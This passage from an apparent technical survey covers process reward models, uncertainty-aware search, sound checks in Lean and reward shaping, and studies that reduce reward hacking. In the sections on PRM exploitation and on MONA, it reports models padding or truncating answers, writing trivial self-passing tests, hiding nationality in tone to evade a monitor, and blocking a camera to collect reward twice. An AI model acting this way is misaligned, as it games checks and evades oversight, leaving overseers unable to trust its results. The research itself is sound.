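An ordinary PRM trained on rollouts learns to predict the fraction that succeed, such as 12 of 16. BetaPRM is trained to assign high probability to the observed number of successes. If prefixes that the PRM represents similarly have very different numbers of successes, a low concentration fits them better than a high one.

A search can then subtract some of the uncertainty from the score. Suppose one prefix has $\mu = 0.80$ and $\kappa = 4$, and another has $\mu = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 99$. Their standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.04. After subtracting one standard deviation from each, the scores are 0.62 and 0.71, so the second prefix now ranks higher.

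On four sets of mathematics problems with images, BetaPRM was better than an ordinary PRM trained on the same data at choosing among 16 finished solutions. The average gain was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model. Some of this gain may come from better estimates of $\mu$ rather than from estimating how uncertain they are.

The paper also uses the uncertainty to decide where to use more computation. The program begins with a few complete solutions and stops if the pessimistic estimate for the best one is higher than the optimistic estimate for every other. Otherwise, it takes the other solution with the highest optimistic estimate, finds the first step whose score is low after allowing for uncertainty, and writes new continuations from just before that step. If no step scores that low, it starts again from the most uncertain one. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than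 always writing 16 solutions and improved accuracy.

Selective extensions in chess similarly spend more search on uncertain lines. But the PRM learns to estimate its uncertainty from the same examples it learns to score from. If a kind of mistake is rare in training, the PRM may be both wrong and confident, as KataGo was about circular groups. High reliability also doesn't mean that a prefix will succeed, because a PRM can be nearly certain that the prefix has a 50% chance of success.

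### Checks that reject only dead ends

All of these scores can lead a search to drop a prefix that would have succeeded. A *sound* partial check cannot, because it rejects a prefix only if every completion fails. With $W(z)$ for viability, as before,

$$\text{the check rejects } z \;\Rightarrow\; W(z) = 0$$

The implication does not run the other way. A sound check may accept any number of dead ends.

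Rohatgi and colleagues tested a simple case in which a language model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". Once the letter appears, later tokens can't remove it, so a program can safely reject the prefix. The usual method, *locally constrained decoding*, blocks each forbidden token and lets the model choose among the rest.

A check for the letter "e" is always right about the text so far, but it ignores what comes next. Suppose that a model is equally likely to begin with either of two phrases, and that 10% of its natural continuations avoid the letter after the first phrase, compared with 90% after the second. Nine out of ten of the sentences it would naturally write without an "e" then begin with the second phrase. Locally constrained decoding still uses the first phrase half the time and then has to force an unnatural ending. Rohatgi and colleagues combined the same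 check with VGB, using a simple estimate that each remaining token has a fixed chance of avoiding the letter. A language-model judge rated the resulting sentences more coherent than those from locally constrained decoding, and another language model assigned them higher probability.

Some sound checks do look ahead. Suppose a string of brackets must balance within 32 characters. If six brackets are still open after 28 characters, the remaining four characters cannot close them all, even though every bracket so far may be in a legal place. A program can detect this dead end by counting the open brackets, without any search, much as Berliner's comparison of distances showed whether a king could catch a pawn.

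Formal proofs are the most important example in mathematics. In a proof language such as Lean, the writer transforms a goal step by step until nothing is left to prove. The checker either rejects each step as invalid or shows the remaining goals. If the writer cannot delete an invalid step, every proof that contains it fails, so rejecting it is sound. In ordinary prose, a model can write that the last line was wrong and carry on, so a sound check can reject almost nothing.

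A checker can approve a step that leaves an unprovable goal. Suppose $n = 3$ and the task is to prove that $n = 2$ or $n = 3$. The writer may choose which half to prove. If it chooses the first, the step is valid, but the remaining goal is $n = 2$, which is false. A search that counted valid steps or remaining goals would not detect this decisive mistake.

A program can add a second check, also sound, that looks for counterexamples, and here it would reject the goal immediately. For harder statements, the check may find no counterexample even when the goal is false, and then it has to accept the prefix. The search still needs a learned score to choose among the prefixes that pass, and that score is prone to the usual errors. But if the program can return to the alternatives it didn't choose, a bad score delays the proof without ruling it out.

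## Training on step scores and supervising long tasks

A search only chooses among answers a language model already writes, but reinforcement learning on the same scores changes the model and can make answers that exploit the scorer more common. Suppose one answer in a hundred exploits a flaw in the scorer, and each round of training raises the odds of such an answer by half. After 12 rounds, 57% of answers will exploit it. The scorer may also become less accurate during training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that training moves a model toward text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

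### Rewarding steps or progress

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the sum of all rewards. If the reward for each step is its PRM score, a model can raise the sum by writing more steps. Suppose that the question alone has a value of 0.5, and compare three solutions:

| Solution | Score after each step | Sum of scores | Last score minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, four steps | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
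| Right, with three extra remarks | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 5.1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, ten steps | 0.6 nine times, then 0 | 5.4 | −0.5 |

The long wrong solution has the highest sum. An extra reward of 1 for a right answer would raise the short solution's sum to only 4.3, still well below the long one's. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that any bonus a program gives at every step can favor longer attempts or a later finish.

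The last column rewards each step only for the change in score. If $\Phi(s_t)$ is the score after $t$ steps, all the scores in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

This is the basis of *potential-based reward shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the ordinary reward for each step. Here $\Phi$ is called the potential, and $\gamma$ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, restates Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem that the added rewards do not change which policies are best if the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end. With $\gamma = 1$, the added rewards in an attempt then sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every answer to a question.

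*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the theorem holds even if the potential is badly wrong. If restating the problem raises the score from 0.5 to 0.95, the model gains 0.45 in reward but loses it by the end of the solution. Delay therefore adds nothing to the total reward, and the real reward for the final answer determines which solutions are best.

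The guarantee has several conditions:

- The potential must be zero at the end. If a length limit cuts off the wrong solution above after nine steps, and the program keeps the last score, the solution earns +0.1 instead of −0.5.
- The discount in the shaping term must match the one used in training. Suppose that a score rises from 0.5 to 0.95 at the first step and falls to 0 at the twentieth. Without a discount, the changes add up to −0.5. If training discounts rewards by 5% per step but the shaping term ignores this, the early gain counts in full and the later loss of 0.95 counts as only 0.36. The misleading step then earns a net +0.09.
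- The potential must not change in the middle of an attempt without a matching correction. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential is updated along with the policy. A 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko extends it to changing potentials, but the scores still have to cancel.

Even when these conditions hold, the theorem concerns the best possible policy, which practical training may not find. Because *TACO* uses GRPO, which rescales rewards within a group of answers, it treats the theorem as support for its design, not as a guarantee. Many other rewards made by language models are not differences in potential, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that bad outputs from those systems can change the best policy.

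Other methods build on the same idea. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount depend on length to discourage long reasoning without progress. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) scores the question alone as zero and keeps the score at the end, so the sum reduces to a score for the finished response and the method never has to score an unfinished one.

### How models exploit a PRM

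*Stop Summation* provides the clearest measurements of summed step rewards. It trains a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then uses it to train Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The paper gives one solution in which the first three steps only plan the work and the other six carry it out. In the table, a step's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, except in the last column, which uses a different rule explained below.

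| Step | PRM score | Advantage, summed scores | Advantage, near-minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under summation, training makes the planning steps more likely and every step of actual work less likely, including two that the PRM scored highly. The model learns to plan and never solve. (The solution in this example ends at the right answer, so the PRM probably misjudged some of the later steps.)

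The proposed repair is to reward a solution for its worst step, as many developers already do when they use a PRM to rank finished solutions. The researchers approximate the minimum by replacing each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

As $\tau$ gets smaller, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. The table uses $\tau = 1$, and the training runs used $\tau = 0.1$. Extra steps no longer add to the total, and step 5, the first step the PRM marked as wrong, is discouraged most.

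Training on summed step scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum step score instead raised the average to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training on checked final answers, and needed only about 30% as many training steps to match that method's accuracy on MATH. Combining the process reward model (PRM) with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Nearly all of that last gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. Without AMC23, the averages are 45.4% for the minimum, 45.3% for checked answers and 46.0% for the combination.

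These figures are also for the best saved version of each model. In every run that used only the PRM, the model eventually learned to exploit it, even when the reward was the minimum step score. In one run this happened at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose sharply and the share of correct answers fell. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it cannot penalize an answer for ending there. Using the minimum makes this worse, because a further step can lower the reward but never raise it.

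Gadetsky and colleagues repeated this kind of training with two PRMs that had the same design and learned from the same solutions. One learned from human labels, and the other learned without labels, from a language model's own probabilities that each step is right. With the first PRM, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed within 50 iterations and wrote empty or almost empty answers. With the second, two mathematics models completed training with no sign of exploitation, and the smaller one scored about four points higher on average than when it was trained with checked answers.

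A general Qwen model did exploit the second PRM, after about 100 iterations, but in a different way. When asked for the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, it correctly wrote that there are two cases, $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and stopped. The PRM scored this at 0.99, and it scored other solutions that stopped after the opening between 0.94 and 0.99.

That score is accurate for a PRM that scores correctness, because the step contains no error. The mistake is rewarding a correct beginning as if it were a solution. A search that stops as soon as a prefix scores well would make the same mistake, which resembles Berliner's positive horizon effect. Here, however, the model has learned to produce such prefixes.

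Checking a tenth of the answers did not prevent exploitation in these experiments, and for the smallest model, exploitation came earlier with the checks than without them. Answer checks can also fail. In one *Stop Summation* run with doubled PRM rewards, the model produced long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

### DeepSeek's objections and later uses

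*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with rules that check final answers. The developers argue that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. They tried process reward models early in the project but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes their reasons: small steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of intermediate steps is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained.

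The first two objections also apply to search, and the disagreements over step labels support them. "Inevitably" is too strong, because two models finished training without exploiting their PRM, although those runs lasted only 532 iterations and longer ones might have ended differently.

By 2026, researchers were again using step scores in training, often without a trained PRM. In *ProcessThinker*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about videos. They ran four rollouts from the end of each step, checked the results against the known answer, and rewarded each response for its average success rate over up to six steps. Accuracy averaged 59.7% across four benchmarks, compared with 57.6% when they rewarded only the final answer and 56.3% for the original model. An equal mixture of the two rewards averaged 57.9%.

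Safe remarks can raise this average, as they can in a search that averages step scores, but the limit on the number of steps keeps the gain small. Checked rollouts are also harder to exploit than a learned score, but they take a lot of compute. With four responses per question and six steps in each response, the method needs 96 continuations per question.

Much of the other recent work concerns *agents*, language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or visiting web pages. A task may take so many actions that an untrained agent never completes it, and a reward given only for success then gives it nothing to learn from. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how four successive versions of an agent did on one task from a command-line benchmark. The first three failed but completed a growing share of the stages (2 of 8, 4 of 7, then 5 of 6), and the fourth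 succeeded. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it shows how step scores can help but not how often.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (November 2026) takes its step scores from a general decision model that its researchers did not train for the purpose, and adds them to the advantage. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores more cautiously, only to decide where to run more rollouts, and rewards the agent for the outcome alone. A bad score then wastes computation or leaves a good branch unexplored, but the agent is not rewarded for text that the scorer overrates. That caution seems justified, since *RLVP* (2026) concludes that most learned step rewards are fragile under training and that simple per-turn rewards can make an agent worse.

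### Answers that reach the length limit

Training on final answers avoids scoring partial work only if the model finishes its solution. Developers set a maximum length, and the grading program normally marks a cut-off solution wrong if it contains no answer. A solution that was one line from the right answer then gets the same reward as a hopeless one, and the model learns to avoid the reasoning in both. This is a kind of horizon effect in the training signal, because the decisive step lies just beyond the cut-off. Unlike most of the chess examples, in which bad moves scored too high, this error gives good work too low a score.

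*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested two remedies while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first leaves cut-off solutions out of the training update, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for them. This raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 30% to 36%.

Leaving them out gives the model no reason to finish in time, however. The second remedy is a penalty that grows gradually near the limit. For a solution of $\ell$ tokens,

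$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \leq 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - \ell}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < \ell \leq 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The program adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. A right answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5, and a slightly shorter one gets slightly more. The researchers added the penalty after another change, and it raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. Because they introduced their changes in sequence, the size of each gain may depend on the order.

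The penalty applies before a solution reaches the limit, so fewer solutions are unfinished when the program scores them. It does not make the program better at scoring unfinished work.

### A cost just past the view

An agent can look ahead before each action by simulating the next few steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove how much this can miss. Their agent looks $k$ steps ahead, counts everything beyond that as zero, and breaks ties with a score for the immediate step. If a task has $H$ steps and no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, there are tasks in which the agent falls short of the best possible result by at least

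$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

Suppose an agent is reorganizing a database and looks three steps ahead. In each part of the job, it can make a backup first or skip it. The two choices look equally good for three steps, but skipping loses one point on the fourth. The step score is slightly higher for skipping, so the agent skips. One step later, the agent can see the loss but can no longer make the backup. It faces the same choice in the next part of the job.

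| Steps ahead, $k$ | Points lost in 41 steps | Points lost in 81 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 19 | 2 | 4 |

Looking ahead seven steps instead of three cuts the loss in half, but with ten possible actions at each step, it also multiplies the number of action sequences to examine by 10,000. Wang and colleagues' construction uses a missed reward instead of a penalty and produces the same gap.

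The result describes a worst case in which every trap sits exactly one step past what the agent can see, and an agent with a longer lookahead is given a new task with the traps moved farther back. The result does not apply to an agent that estimates the value of the position where its lookahead stops, because an accurate estimate there would reveal the missing backup.

The experiments in the same paper suggest that such traps matter in practice. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered questions by following links through a database of facts, and Wang and colleagues identified first moves that scored well immediately but led to poor results. Greedy search and beam search often chose these traps, as expected, since a trap by definition has a high immediate score. The stronger evidence is that lookahead chose them much less often and that the first move decided the outcome. When the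 researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods did about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. The database always contained a path to the answer and every move had a known result, so these tasks were more like a board game than most agent work is.

### Approval without later results

Training on final results can teach an agent to foresee distant losses, because the eventual loss lowers the value of the early action that led to it. But it also teaches the agent to take any early action that makes a later reward easier to obtain dishonestly. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose giving up this foresight to keep the agent from learning such actions.

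In their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), an overseer looks at each action and judges how useful it will be for the rest of the task. Training then chooses the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add all later rewards. Under MONA, later rewards have no influence on the current action, so an agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off several steps later.

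Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards, and a Gemini 1.5 Flash model acted in two steps.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Another model rewarded tests that were valid and correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate high-quality tests.

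In a loan-review task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one. The monitor detected almost none of this, but the decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and accuracy was about as high as possible without using nationality.

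A simple program had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the block go in. With a long enough horizon, the program learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and collect the reward twice. With a horizon of one step and a good approval signal, it did the task as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the program had to plan several steps ahead to succeed, but it still worked without cheating over a range of horizons.

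MONA prevents only tricks that need more than one step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output, and an agent can still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

The source of the approval matters as much as the short horizon. In a further loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the results when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten text. The hidden signals returned, because rewritten text that conveyed nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. Farquhar and colleagues rule out rollout labels like those in *Math-Shepherd* for this reason. The danger is smaller for a mathematics problem with a fixed answer key, because no earlier step can alter the key.

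A drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Experts first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol was a blunder, and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, and under MONA the eventual win could not have corrected that judgment. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They intended it for future systems whose plans people can no longer check.

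Approval is a static evaluation of unfinished work, so it can also have a horizon effect. If the overseer of the database job does not foresee the harm a missing backup will cause, the agent will skip the backup every time, and later losses will not correct this behavior. MONA never cancels an early overestimate, as potential-based shaping does. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that counts real rewards for the next few steps and then adds the overseer's approval of the resulting state. This has the same form as a depth-limited chess search with an evaluation at the end. A longer horizon makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunity to game the reward.

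A better-informed overseer would make fewer such mistakes, but relying on other people's judgment is also risky. If traders in a prediction market estimated how well each loan summary would turn out, some might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the price was high.
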